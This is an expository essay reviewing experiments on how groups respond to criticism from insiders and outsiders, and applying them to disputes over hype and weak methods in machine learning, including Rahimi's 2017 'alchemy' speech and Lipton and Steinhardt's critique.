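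Suppose a biologist and a civil servant read an article in which a journalist says that machine learning researchers exaggerate their results. If the effect is purely defensive, these two should judge the complaint as they would if a machine learning researcher had written it. The journalist's being an outsider would put off only some readers inside the field, probably those most attached to it.

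If people apply a general rule, the biologist and the civil servant will also think a little less of the journalist, so a researcher who made the same complaint would have an advantage with the public as well as with colleagues. The rule should also apply when machine learning researchers say that journalists don't understand the technology. Other researchers should find this less acceptable than the same remark from a journalist. If they only defend their own group, they have no reason to object to it.

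If an onlooker such as the biologist follows a general rule against outsiders criticising a group, her opinion of the article partly reflects who wrote it, so she is not a neutral judge of whether the journalist was unfair. An engineer's irritation with the journalist also need not be wounded pride, since the engineer might feel the same about a journalist who criticised biology.

The rule may be weaker for journalists than for the foreigners in these experiments, because criticising groups they don't belong to is part of their job. Many onlookers also have a stake in machine learning, whereas the British readers weren't affected by whether the criticism of Australians was true. A civil servant whose department is about to buy an AI system, for example, needs to know whether its makers exaggerate, and may welcome criticism of them even from an outsider.

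## When insider critics lose their advantage

People reliably prefer insider critics in ordinary conditions. Thürmer and colleagues found this preference on every measure they used in Canada, China and Japan. But in most experiments on the effect, people read a few sentences about their group in private, and little depends on their answers. Groups often hear criticism in less comfortable circumstances, perhaps while a rival is attacking them or a reporter is taking notes.

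The gap between insider and outsider critics can close because listeners become kinder to outsiders or harsher to insiders. When researchers have made the circumstances worse, the gap has closed mostly because listeners became harsher to insiders.

### Threat and conflict

Adelman and Dasgupta (2018), in *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism*, ran three experiments on people who felt their group was under threat. These people found insiders' criticism no more persuasive than outsiders'. The results suggest that threat made them suspicious of the insiders' motives, which fits the motive account of the intergroup sensitivity effect.

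In a final experiment, Adelman and Dasgupta reversed the damage by reminding people of the importance of dissent and free speech, which made criticism more persuasive even though the threat was still high.

Open conflict with another group has a similar effect, though perhaps for a different reason. In *United we stand*, Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois (2010) had Muslims in Indonesia read either an article about intense conflict between Muslims and Christians there or a neutral article. They then gave participants part of an interview in which the speaker criticised Muslims, telling some that the speaker was a Muslim and others that the speaker was a Christian. Those who had read about the conflict were more negative towards the Muslim critic and the critic's comments, enough that the intergroup sensitivity effect disappeared.

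However, the article about conflict did not change what participants thought of the critic's motives or how much they agreed with the criticism. A Muslim reader may have thought the speaker meant well and had a point, but still objected to the criticism as disloyal or badly timed.

The two studies disagree about why insiders lose their advantage. Ariyanto and colleagues may have missed a change in perceived motives, since failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Or a vague threat may make people wonder whose side a critic is on, while a conflict with a known enemy makes them want everyone to keep quiet. An insider can reduce suspicion by showing goodwill, but more proof of goodwill will not help if listeners already accept that the critic means well and object to the timing.

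### Who hears the criticism

An Australian who tells other Australians that their country is racist might get them to change. If she says it to a foreign newspaper, she also tells foreigners what is wrong with Australia. Australians may accept the criticism in the first case and resent it in the second, even if they think she is right.

Elder, Sutton and Douglas (2005), in *Keeping it to Ourselves*, found the usual preference for insiders when the critic spoke in private, but not when the critic was clearly addressing a large public audience. Their second experiment used only insider critics and varied the size of the audience and who was in it. People took the criticism worse and thought less of the speaker when the audience came from another group.

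In *Keeping it in-house*, Hornsey and colleagues (2005) found across three experiments that people responded worse to insiders who took their criticism to outsiders than to those who kept it within the group. In one experiment, the critics who went to outsiders aroused more negative feelings. In another, participants rated these critics' personalities lower and thought they were doing the group more damage. In the last, people with a moderate attachment to the group also agreed less with the criticism if outsiders were hearing it, even though the audience has no bearing on whether a criticism is true.

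Publicity alone may not matter. In the first of the Dutch poster experiments, Adelman and Verkuyten told some of their 808 participants that the man had hung the poster in the front window of a house, and others that he had hung it in the window of a community centre. The location made no difference to any of the results. But anyone walking past can read a poster in a front window, so both versions had roughly the same audience.

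Ma made the bolder prediction that an audience of outsiders would reverse the effect, so that people would judge an insider more harshly than an outsider for the same words. Americans read a post claiming either that Americans are obsessed with guns or that they have no culture. The writer was either American ("James Smith") or Chinese ("Zhang Wei"), and the post appeared either in a closed Facebook group or on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The prediction failed, since the writer's nationality made no difference on either site. Ma suggests that Zhang Wei may have seemed well qualified to make these complaints, because few people would say the same of China.

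Participants did, however, feel that the criticism harmed their image as Americans more when it appeared on Weibo. This difference was largest among people who thought the post would have little influence on Chinese opinion, and it faded among those who thought it would have a lot. Perhaps the second group assumed that Chinese people would eventually hear about the criticism wherever it appeared.

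Ma also found that people who felt more of this embarrassment agreed slightly more with the criticism, were slightly less angry with the critic, and were slightly keener to change their behaviour. Ma didn't assign people to feel embarrassed, so the embarrassment may not have caused these differences. Still, an insider who criticises the group in front of outsiders may make herself unpopular and also make the group more likely to deal with the problem.

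### Who sees the reply

Insider critics may also lose their advantage when listeners think their own group can see how they respond. In *Strategic defensiveness*, Hornsey, Frederiks and colleagues (2007) had Australians respond to criticism of Australia from an insider or an outsider. Those who thought their answers were private showed the intergroup sensitivity effect, but on some measures it disappeared among those who thought other Australians could see their answers.

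A second experiment tested how social science students responded to criticism of their group. This time the effect shrank only when the students watching had relatively high status. In both experiments, people were more defensive in public than in private when the critic was an insider, but they responded to outsiders about the same either way.

The obvious interpretation is that people were showing off their loyalty. A student who privately thinks the critic has a point may not want to admit it in front of people whose opinion counts. The student has less need to pretend when the critic is an outsider, because the student would have answered defensively anyway. Being watched might also make people feel more loyal than usual, in which case their answers were sincere, but that would not easily explain why the audience's status should matter.

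This is a problem for anyone studying the machine learning field, because most of the evidence is what researchers wrote in public, with colleagues and possible future employers reading. If they behave like the Australians and the students, their public replies to a critical colleague will be more hostile than their private opinions, while their replies to a journalist will be closer to what they think. An observer who reads only the public replies might conclude that the field treats both critics alike and be wrong about what its members believe.

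### Newcomers and rule-breakers

In another set of studies from 2007, Hornsey and colleagues found that newcomers who criticised a group met more resistance than established members did. PsyBlog's *How Newcomers Can Influence Established Groups* reports that newcomers could reduce this resistance by distancing themselves from a group they used to belong to. This made criticism seem more legitimate from newcomers and established members alike, probably because it made them seem more committed to their present group.

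A physicist who moved into machine learning last year might therefore get a better hearing for her complaints about the field's experiments if she doesn't keep saying how much better physicists do things. But the comparison with physics might be the most useful thing she has to offer.

A critic's past behavior matters as well as how long she has belonged to the group. Tarrant and Campbell (2007), in *Responses to within‐group criticism*, studied reactions to insiders who had followed or broken the group's norms. Participants were most sensitive to comments from norm-breakers, whether they praised or criticized the group, so they seem to have distrusted these members in general. The reaction depended partly on how strongly participants thought the speaker identified with the group, so it may be another case of insiders getting no special tolerance when they seem weakly attached. In one of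 the two studies, a critic's past behavior mattered only to participants who were strongly attached to the group.

### Whether time helps

Psychologists have described a "sleeper effect", in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive later, as people forget where they heard it. If this happened with criticism of a group, the insider's advantage over outsiders would wear off with time.

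Hiew and Hornsey (2010), in *Does time reduce resistance to out‐group critics?*, tested whether students' preference for insider critics fades with time. A critic from either the students' own faculty area or a different one attacked the students' area, and a control group heard no criticism. The students preferred the insider at first, and this preference had not significantly decreased three to four weeks later, even though they remembered rather little of the criticism by then.

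One thing did improve. Immediately after hearing the outsider, students were more biased in favour of their own group, and this faded over the following weeks. So an outsider's criticism may not do lasting harm to relations between two groups, but waiting a month will not make it welcome. (A gap that has "not significantly decreased" may still have shrunk a little.)

### The black sheep effect

A large body of research on the black sheep effect seems to contradict the insider's advantage. The effect is the tendency to judge a deviant member of one's own group more harshly than a comparable member of another group. A scientist who plagiarises embarrasses other scientists, who may condemn him loudly to show that he isn't typical of them. They can be more relaxed about a novelist who plagiarises, because the novelist doesn't affect their reputation.

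Ma describes several conditions that strengthen the effect, such as doubt about whether the group really is better than its rivals. Strong attachment to the group can also strengthen it. According to *Redefining Loyalty* (2026), people who identify strongly with a group often react more harshly to its deviants, but may also be more likely to dissent themselves if they think the group is betraying its values. A group's harshest critics and the people angriest with those critics could therefore be equally devoted to it.

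Experiments usually show that insider critics do better than outsiders, but the black sheep effect seems to predict the opposite if criticising one's own group is a kind of deviance. Reiman and Killoran (2022), in *When group members dissent*, tested both effects together on supporters of the two main American parties. Participants read about Robert C., a man from either their own party or the other one. In the first study (637 people), he criticised either the Democrats or the Republicans. In the second (647 people), he insulted one of them.

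Both effects appeared in both studies, which is possible because they rest on different comparisons. The table shows these comparisons for a reader who is a Democrat.

| Effect | What the reader compares | Whom the reader judges more harshly |
|---|---|---|
| Intergroup sensitivity | A Democrat and a Republican who both criticise Democrats | The Republican |
| Black sheep | A Democrat who criticises Democrats and a Republican who criticises Republicans | The Democrat |

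Suppose our Democrat gives a negativity score of 5 to a Republican who criticises Democrats, 4 to a Democrat who criticises Democrats, and 2 to a Republican who criticises Republicans. The intergroup sensitivity effect is 5 − 4 = 1, and the black sheep effect is 4 − 2 = 2. Whether the Democratic critic seems well or badly treated therefore depends on which Republican we compare him with.

It is less clear that the score of 4 includes any punishment for disloyalty. The black sheep comparison changes the target of the criticism as well as the critic. Most Democrats probably agree with a Republican who says that the Republican party has gone wrong, and may be pleased to hear it. They would prefer him to a critic of Democrats even if they had no feelings about loyalty. Black sheep experiments about plagiarism avoid this problem, because the offence is the same whoever commits it, and nobody benefits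 from a novelist's plagiarism. Reiman and Killoran suggest that concern for one's social identity may explain both effects.

Participants were also more tolerant of insults from members of their own party. Insults contain little useful advice, so the insider's advantage doesn't seem to depend on saying anything constructive. Surprisingly, the advantage survived even though American parties are in more or less permanent conflict, which the Indonesian study suggests should remove it. Perhaps conflict does this only when people have just been reminded of it. An article about intense religious conflict is also a stronger reminder than the name of a political party.

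The two lines of research disagree about seniority as well. Newcomers meet more resistance than established members when they criticise a group. But Ma recounts a 2010 study by Pinto and colleagues in which people punished full members for deviant opinions more than they punished new or marginal members, because full members have the most influence on how the group looks. Seniority may make people take a criticism more seriously and also make them angrier with the critic. This would explain both results, though nobody seems to have tested it in a single experiment.

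Another study in Ma's review suggests how criticism differs from other kinds of deviance. Van der Toorn and colleagues found in 2015 that people felt more threatened by a moral offence such as plagiarism when the offender belonged to their own group. The difference disappeared if they could discuss the offence and suggest how the group could improve. Unlike most plagiarists, a critic gives the group that chance, at least if listeners think the critic wants the group to improve.

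### When the criticism is personal

Rösler and colleagues mention a result from their earlier experiments that also seems to conflict with the intergroup sensitivity effect. People who received negative feedback about themselves were more upset at that moment if it came from a member of their own group than if it came from an outsider.

This is consistent with the intergroup sensitivity effect, because people can be hurt by a criticism without rejecting it. They may be hurt because they take it seriously. If a respected colleague calls a researcher's latest paper careless, the researcher may lose sleep over it and then redo the experiments, but may ignore the same comment from a stranger online. Rösler and colleagues interpret the stronger emotional reaction as a sign that people care more about what insiders think. This interpretation also fits their workplace study, in which people said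 they had acted on insiders' criticism more than on outsiders'.

The feedback was also about the participants themselves. People can assume that a complaint about their whole group applies to somebody else, which they cannot do when the complaint is about them personally. In real disputes, the two kinds of complaint are hard to separate. A machine learning researcher who says that the field exaggerates will probably have to name some papers, and the people who wrote them are likely to be hurt in a way that the rest of the field is not.

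### A researcher who goes to the press

Suppose a machine learning researcher tells a newspaper that companies are releasing systems they haven't tested properly. Legislators are debating new rules for the industry, and several companies face lawsuits. She is an insider, so the basic effect predicts that her colleagues will take the criticism better from her than from the reporter. But she is speaking in public, to outsiders, while her group is under threat, and each of these conditions has removed the insider's advantage in at least one experiment.

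Her colleagues will therefore probably treat her much as they would treat an outsider who said the same thing. They are unlikely to treat her worse, since the experiments on threat, conflict and audience reduced the insider's advantage to about zero, and Ma tried and failed to reverse it. If they do, the cause is something else, such as anger at having their own work named.

Threat should affect researchers at the companies facing lawsuits more than university researchers, who have less to fear. The company researchers are likely to be quicker to question an insider critic's motives and less willing to give her the benefit of the doubt.

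She would probably do better at a workshop for other researchers, though perhaps not by much. Machine learning researchers put most of their papers online and argue about them on social media, so her colleagues may assume that reporters will hear whatever she says. Ma's results suggest that the venue makes less difference when colleagues assume this.

Her colleagues' public comments should also be harsher than their private ones, especially if senior people are reading. An anonymous survey taken the same week would be a good test. If the answers were as hostile as the public comments, displays of loyalty would not explain the hostility.

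These predictions assume that the conditions have the same effects in machine learning as they did among Australians, Indonesians and students, and that those effects persist when the conditions are combined. The experiments mostly varied one or two conditions at a time, but in real cases they usually occur together. Timnit Gebru's departure from Google became a public dispute about the company's treatment of an internal critic, and employees who sign open letters about safety address both the public and their colleagues. If the reaction in such a case is hostile, we can't tell which condition produced it.

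People outside the field may respond differently. *Promoting intergroup openness and support for equality* summarises research, mostly on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, in which people heard someone from the other side criticise that side. They thought the speaker was taking a risk, which made the speaker more credible, and they became more open to the other side's point of view. Newspaper readers are not in conflict with machine learning researchers in the same way, but they may make a similar inference about a researcher who criticises her own industry while it is being sued. If so, colleagues who attack her in public will make the risk more obvious, and so make her more believable to everyone else.

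## What resentment makes people do, and what softens it

Most of the experiments described so far ended with a questionnaire. People give up nothing by ticking a box to say that a foreigner's comment was unfair, and they may soon forget the comment. To find out whether people act on their resentment, researchers have to test whether they will give something up to react.

### Answering back against the clock

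In Thürmer and colleagues' word-puzzle experiments, mentioned earlier, the longer participants spent replying to criticism, the less time they had for the puzzles. In the first experiment, 118 students at the University of Wyoming read a comment complaining that Wyoming students lacked culture and diversity, supposedly written by either a fellow student or a student at Colorado State University, a nearby rival. The complaint had some basis, since Wyoming has no large cities and little ethnic variety. The students had five minutes, counted down by a clock on the screen, to write as long a reply as they liked and then solve anagrams in the time left.

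| Average result | Insider critic | Outsider critic |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent replying | 90 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Anagrams solved | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Replies attacking the critic | 3% | 21% |

The extra 39 seconds were 13% of the time available. Students who answered the outsider solved fewer anagrams because they had left themselves less time, probably not because anger made it harder to think. The number they solved per minute did not reliably depend on who the critic was, either in this experiment or across all five.

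Who had written the comment made little difference to how much students disagreed with it, but it did change how they treated the writer. One reply called the commenter "the one who is close minded".

In the next two experiments, participants had to give up more to reply. In the second, 153 students at the University of Konstanz in Germany read that Europeans were old-fashioned and arrogant. Any time they didn't spend replying, they could spend watching a funny Asterix cartoon. They spent 138 seconds answering an American critic and 116 answering a European one, though the difference was clear only among students who rated the cartoon low or middling. They attacked the American in 59% of replies and the European in 29%. These figures may be so high because the students had to identify where the critic was from and rate the critic's motives just before replying.

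In the third experiment, 123 Wyoming students earned a lottery ticket for a $30 gift card with each anagram they solved. The extra time they spent on the outsider shrank to 9 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but they still attacked the outsider twice as often as the insider (26% against 13%). Perhaps they were less willing to write a long rebuttal when it might reduce their chance of winning, but still added insults because those take only a few seconds.

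Thürmer and colleagues then pooled all five experiments, leaving out the students who had done a group affirmation exercise in the last two. The critic's group had an effect of 0.50 on how much students attacked the critic, 0.36 on how long they spent replying, and only 0.22 on how much they disagreed with the comment. Students also disparaged the outsider's group slightly more (0.20), but they did not praise their own group more (0.01).

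One possible reason is that students already know what Wyoming students are like. When they learn that the writer goes to Colorado State, they can see why the writer might want to be rude about Wyoming, but they learn nothing new about Wyoming itself. They therefore have more reason to change their opinion of the writer than of the criticism.

The difference between 0.50 and 0.22 is fairly uncertain because the margins of error overlap slightly. The first merger experiment by Liang and colleagues also seems to show the opposite, since the critic's company affected ratings of the complaint more than ratings of the critic's personality. But participants rated how negative the complaint was, and people can think a complaint is both very negative and true.

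If the pattern holds, outsiders who judge the success of their criticism by the insults they receive will underestimate it, because some people who call a journalist ignorant may still agree with much of the article.

### Paying to punish a critic

A long reply might only show that the critic's remark interested someone. Choosing to lose money so that the critic loses some too is stronger evidence of resentment.

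*Beyond motivated reasoning* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2018) describes five experiments with 787 people in total. Participants paid more to punish an outsider than an insider who had made the same criticism. They were also more willing to exclude outsiders from a pool of research participants and to reject their offers in an ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything.

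Thürmer describes one of the set-ups in an article for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Participants first took a difficult quiz, on European art and culture for Americans and on recent trends and pop culture for Europeans. They then read a comment by either an American or a European that called their group uncultured (for Americans) or antiquated (for Europeans). Finally, they decided whether the commenter deserved a bonus, knowing that withholding it would cost them some of their own money. They gave up more money to withhold it from an outsider than from a member of their own group.

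*Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2022) reports that neutral comments did not lead to costly punishment in the one experiment that included them. This suggests that the punishment reflects more than a dislike of giving money to foreigners. The neutral comments served as a control, as praise did in the 2002 experiments.

The punishment is probably mild on average, since the critic's nationality had only a small effect on the bonus in the later three-country study. Participants also could not argue with the critic or walk away, so the experiments may overstate how often people punish critics when they have other ways to respond.

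Independent evidence is also scarce. The *Beyond motivated reasoning* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one successful replication of the 2018 study, the 2021 experiment with bystanders, which the same two researchers ran.

### Football supporters and climate campaigners

Recent studies from the University of Salzburg project cover groups and subjects that people already argue about. Braid, Thürmer and colleagues (2025) studied supporters of the Austrian national football team during the 2024 European championship and report that criticism from another group promoted aggression. Supporters at a tournament have chosen their team and are watching it compete against other groups, so they probably react more strongly than employees or students would.

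Thürmer, McLeod and McCrea (2026), in *Group processes and climate change*, studied criticism that outsiders have good reason to make, because one country's emissions affect the climate everywhere. American and European participants read comments criticising the United States and Europe for doing too little about climate change. They consistently rejected the criticism more when the writer was Chinese than when the writer was from their own region.

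Participants were, however, as willing to accept the criticism from the other Western region as from their own. In the Konstanz experiment, by contrast, European students resented an American critic. The results may differ because an American who criticises the West belongs to the group she is criticising, while an American who criticises Europeans does not.

An outsider can sometimes become an insider by criticising a larger group that both sides belong to. A cognitive scientist who says that machine learning researchers test their systems badly is an outsider to them. If she says that everyone who studies intelligence tests it badly, she includes herself and may get a better hearing. But machine learning researchers may then think she mainly means psychologists.

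The preference for Western critics appeared only among participants who believed at least moderately that climate change exists. People who deny it presumably reject a call for action whoever makes it. The finding was exploratory, but it suggests that the messenger may matter most to people who might otherwise accept the message.

### Writing about the group's values first

According to Thürmer and colleagues, people argue with outsiders to protect their group's image. If so, giving them another way to protect it should leave them less reason to argue. The researchers tested this with group affirmation, the writing exercise mentioned earlier.

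In the fourth word-puzzle experiment, 128 Wyoming students ranked ten values, some of them from the state's "Cowboy Ethics", by their importance to the group. Half then wrote about why their top value mattered to Wyoming students. The others wrote about why their lowest-ranked value might matter to students at another university. Everyone then read the critical comment and divided their time between a reply and the anagrams, as before.

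The fifth experiment, with 134 students, used a critic from the University of Colorado at Boulder. This time the comparison group ranked the values but wrote nothing about them. Thürmer and colleagues made this change because writing about another university might itself have affected how the earlier comparison group felt about outsiders.

| Seconds spent replying | Insider critic | Outsider critic | Extra time for outsider |
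|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 4, no affirmation | 120 | 160 | 40 |
| Experiment 4, affirmation | 138 | 119 | −19 |
| Experiment 5, no affirmation | 103 | 122 | 19 |
| Experiment 5, affirmation | 140 | 128 | −12 |

(The text of the paper says at one point that the unaffirmed students in Experiment 4 spent less time on the outsider. The table in the paper shows that they spent more.)

In Experiment 4, the extra time that the outsider got fell with affirmation from 40 seconds to −19, a change of 59 seconds that would be unlikely if affirmation did nothing. In Experiment 5, the change was 31 seconds and not statistically significant, so it did not confirm the first result.

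Thürmer and colleagues then combined the two experiments. The outsider's comment increased reply time by 0.38 standard deviations without affirmation and reduced it by 0.25 with affirmation, and the difference between these effects was significant. This is some evidence that affirmation works, but the same result from a new, larger experiment would be more convincing.

Experiment 5 is also less encouraging than the pooled result suggests. Affirmation closed the gap there because students wrote much longer replies to the insider and slightly longer ones to the outsider. Thürmer and colleagues think writing the essay may have made it easier to write more afterwards. Among students who had read the outsider's comment, those who had done the affirmation solved 3.6 anagrams, against 3.9 for those who hadn't. In Experiment 4, affirmation raised this number from 3.2 to 4.5.

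At best, affirmation seems to shorten the argument. It didn't make students more receptive to what the outsider had said. In both experiments, affirmed students agreed with the outsider less than other students did, though the difference was small in Experiment 4 and tiny in Experiment 5. They also continued to attack the critic. With affirmation, the average attack score, from 0 for no attack to 1 for an attack, went from 0.24 to 0.21 in Experiment 4 and from 0.12 to 0.18 in Experiment 5.

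In the SPSP article, Thürmer suggests that people who dread political arguments at Thanksgiving should first ask their relatives what is good about the relatives' own side. This might well make dinner more pleasant, but in the experiments the researchers asked for the affirmation, and they did so before the students had heard from any critic. Relatives who expect an argument may take the question as a trick.

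### Starting with praise

In 2008, Hornsey and colleagues tested three ways of phrasing criticism of people's nationality. In the first, the critic praised the group before criticising it. In the second, which the researchers call balanced criticism, the critic also admitted the faults of their own group. In the third, the critic said the complaint applied only to some members.

*They Have a Point* (Ireland, Turner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. Praise made people less defensive towards insiders and outsiders alike, so they were still more defensive towards outsiders. Balanced criticism helped outsiders and narrowed the gap the most. Limiting the criticism to some members made no difference, which is surprising, because "some Australians are racist" is a much weaker claim than "Australians are racist".

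Ireland and colleagues tested the first two techniques again on African American, European American and Latino American students. Each student read an interview in which a young man made three criticisms of the student's racial group. The criticisms included claims that African Americans spank their children more than others do, that European Americans have a serious drug problem, and that Latino Americans commit a lot of crime. The researchers recruited 1,290 participants but excluded many who had rushed or failed checks, which left 827 for the main analysis.

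The table shows how favourably the students rated the comments on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings combine answers to questions such as whether the comments were fair, constructive and true.

| Critic | African American | European American | Latino American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, criticism only | 3.88 | 4.16 | 3.83 |
| Outsider, criticism only | 2.40 | 3.67 | 2.44 |
| Outsider, also criticises own group | 2.79 | 3.56 | 2.60 |
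| Outsider, praises first | 3.24 | 4.36 | 3.61 |

Praise helped outsiders in all three groups. Among African Americans, it closed a little over half of the gap between the outsider and the insider:

(3.24 − 2.40) / (3.88 − 2.40) = 0.84 / 1.48 ≈ 57%

The same calculation gives 84% for Latino Americans. Among European Americans, the outsider who began with praise scored slightly higher than the insider. The paper's abstract says that praise did not reduce the effect among African Americans, but the rise of 0.84 points was statistically significant. This may mean only that the outsider still scored well below the insider.

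Ireland and colleagues compared an outsider who paid compliments with an insider who paid none. They did not test an insider who began with praise, so their results don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that praise leaves the gap unchanged. If the insider had paid compliments too, his ratings might have risen, as they did in 2008, and the gap might have reappeared.

The ratings may also make praise look more effective than it is. Students rated the speaker's comments about race as a whole, and in this condition those comments included three compliments. A student who liked the compliments and rejected every criticism could still have given a higher rating than one who heard only the criticisms. It would be better to have students rate each criticism separately.

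Still, an outsider who wants to be heard probably has little to lose by starting with honest praise, whether or not it would help an insider just as much.

### Admitting one's own group's faults

Balanced criticism worked best in the 2008 study, but it made no significant difference in any of the three groups in the later one. The result is least certain for the African American students, whose ratings rose by 0.39 points. Only 75 of them took part in this comparison, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

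The two studies used different kinds of admission. In the 2008 study, the critic accused both countries of the same fault, a failure to deal with racism, while the critics in the later study accused each racial group of different faults. A man who tells Latino Americans that they commit crimes and then adds that his own group abuses prescription drugs has not shown that he understands their problem. He may sound like someone who believes stereotypes about everybody. Ireland and colleagues suggest that listeners had already decided the critic was prejudiced, so his remarks about his own group came too late to change their minds.

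Rösler and colleagues think that admitting the same fault helps because it shows that the critic is not hostile and has something in common with the listeners. If they are right, a journalist who complains that machine learning researchers exaggerate their results would do better to admit that newspapers also exaggerate scientific results than to admit that newspapers have poor taste in headlines. The researchers have probably already noticed the newspapers' exaggeration.

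Critics can also say that they mean well. Judging by the donation experiment, this may protect the critic's reputation more than it helps the argument.

An outsider may get more help from someone inside the group than from finding the right words. Rösler and colleagues mention research by McCrea and Thürmer in which listeners were less negative about criticism from an outsider, a vaccine expert, if fellow members had openly embraced it. This requires at least one member to agree in public, which may be difficult if other members regard agreement as disloyal.

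### Whether resented criticism changes conduct

People can dislike a criticism and still act on it, perhaps because it embarrasses them. Outsiders might even be better placed than insiders to prompt action, since a group that cares about its reputation has a reason to prove outsiders wrong.

Ireland and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Rabinovich and colleagues that supports this idea, although it used a backhanded compliment instead of open criticism. Outsiders gave external reasons for a group's good behaviour, such as saying that students recycle because they get an incentive. Members saw this as a threat to their image and then did better on tasks related to the praise, presumably to show that they didn't need the incentive.

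In a 2015 study, Rabinovich and Morton found that criticism from outsiders was better than criticism from insiders at getting people to say they would act to protect the environment. The advantage was greatest when the critic blamed the group's norms and values, which gives members more reason to worry about how the group looks.

In other studies, people responded better to criticism from insiders. In the workplace research by Rösler and colleagues, people remembered acting less on criticism from outsiders than on criticism from insiders. Thürmer and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Brander and Hornsey on the war in Iraq as evidence that people have weaker intentions to act on an outsider's criticism. Ireland and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which meat eaters heard that they should eat less meat. The meat eaters became more interested in information about sustainable behaviour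 when the critic was a fellow meat eater than when the critic was vegan.

Ireland and colleagues expected criticism from outsiders to make people more willing to act than criticism from insiders. They asked participants how willing they were to do things that would address the criticisms, such as volunteering for an organisation that works to prevent drug abuse. Neither the critic's race nor the use of praise or balanced criticism made a significant difference. Latino American students rated the outsider's comments 1.39 points lower than the insider's, a very large gap, but there was no reliable sign that this made them less willing to act.

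This could mean that resentment does little to stop people from improving. But every participant in the study heard some criticism, so we don't know how willing students would have been without it. The average answers ranged from 3.73 among European Americans to 4.25 among African Americans, on a scale that ended at 5. Many of these students may already have favoured volunteering, in which case neither critic needed to persuade them.

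The higher average among African Americans is also hard to interpret because each racial group heard different criticisms and answered questions about different remedies. The remedies offered to African Americans may just have been more attractive.

The type of criticism may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Rabinovich and Morton's outsiders were most effective when they blamed the group's own values. Some of the problems in the later study, such as unhealthy food in African American neighbourhoods, have causes that students can't easily change. Ireland and colleagues had their critics blame the group's values too, but participants may not have believed the critics. If so, an outsider's criticism may be more likely to change conduct when members accept that the fault is theirs and can do something about it.

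## Complaints about hype and weak methods in machine learning

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the main machine learning conference. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said in his speech (Synced, 2017), and the audience applauded for 40 seconds. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, replied online that the charge was insulting and wrong.

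Rahimi was clearly an insider. He and Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had won the award for an influential machine learning paper. He got an angry answer even though he had high standing and was talking to colleagues, both of which should have helped him.

### The alchemy speech

Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, says the speech was about the growing gap between what machine learning methods can do and what researchers understand about them. One example was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. It worked extremely well, but Rahimi and Recht said they didn't understand why.

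Another example was gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, which adjusts the network's settings a little at a time to reduce its errors. Researchers keep changing a network's design until gradient descent works on it. According to Recht, a method that fits the training data faster can therefore produce a network that does worse on new data.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun agreed that understanding is good but said that inventions usually come first. People built steam engines before they had thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before they understood aerodynamics. He also thought the criticism was dangerous. He said the field had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years, although they worked, because nobody could guarantee that training them would succeed. Researchers had turned instead to methods with tidier mathematics, including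 "1957-style random feature methods", which was probably a dig at Rahimi, whose winning paper was about random features.

LeCun told Rahimi to "fix it" by working on the theory of deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks) instead of complaining that others hadn't. He defended his group, saying Rahimi had insulted "a whole community". But he also answered the argument in detail, called the talk entertaining, and didn't suggest that Rahimi was incompetent or wished the field harm.

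Rahimi's reply, *Response to Yann LeCun*, was conciliatory. He wrote that a colleague had given him the same advice a year earlier, that he had found the task overwhelming, and that the speech was "a plea for others to help". He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, rather than more theory, so that newcomers could learn what experts like LeCun knew by intuition.

If so, the two men disagreed less than it seemed. The blog post *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), whose author had enjoyed the speech, says that LeCun made good points but partly argued against things Rahimi hadn't said. Recht wrote that he and Rahimi had used "alchemy" to describe a method that gets practical results, not as an insult. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) similarly compares early cryptography to alchemy, and notes that alchemists apparently made many practical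 discoveries. Most people, however, associate alchemy with quackery, so LeCun's reading was understandable.

Recht also corrected the speech. One of its examples of unstable training turned out to be a software bug, in which a program rounded 0.999 up to 1 and then divided by zero. And Rahimi had been so nervous that he left out a sentence praising batch normalisation, which made that part seem dismissive.

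Other insiders took Rahimi's side. According to Quartz's *Google’s engineers say that “magic spells” are ruining AI research*, Csaba Szepesvari of DeepMind complained that a paper is more likely to be published if it beats a benchmark, a standard test, than if it explains how the software works. François Chollet of Google said that people relied on "folklore and magic spells", according to an article that Bownds (2018) excerpted. The same article says Rahimi suggested that researchers do ablation studies, which remove parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes, and check whether an improvement on some cases makes others worse.

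The applause for the speech tells us little about how many people intended to work differently.

### Critics who include themselves

Seven months later, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) made a more detailed complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describing four bad habits with examples from named papers.

The first was to present speculation as explanation. The paper that introduced batch normalisation attributed the technique's success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", a term it never defined precisely. Other researchers repeated this explanation as fact, but later work cast doubt on it.

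Researchers also often failed to find out what had caused an improvement. In one case, a series of gains that authors had credited to new network designs came from better tuning of the settings. With equally careful tuning, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 beat all the new ones.

The third habit was "mathiness", or using mathematics to impress. An experienced colleague had once told Lipton that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers take them as a sign of depth. The last was misleading language, such as calling a task "reading comprehension" when it required much less. On one such test, a single sentence of the passage was enough to answer 73% of the questions.

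Lipton and Steinhardt took great care in presenting their criticism. They described themselves as "insiders offering a critical introspective look, not as sniping outsiders". They criticised their own papers and otherwise preferred examples from established researchers, because students would find it harder to reply. They also quoted Drew McDermott's 1976 warning to AI researchers: "if we can't criticize ourselves, someone else will save us the trouble".

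Lipton and Steinhardt evidently expected their membership in the field to help, and thought they should mention it even to readers who knew who they were. They thanked more than twenty people, including Rahimi, for comments on the draft. So some colleagues were willing to help, though Lipton and Steinhardt had chosen whom to ask.

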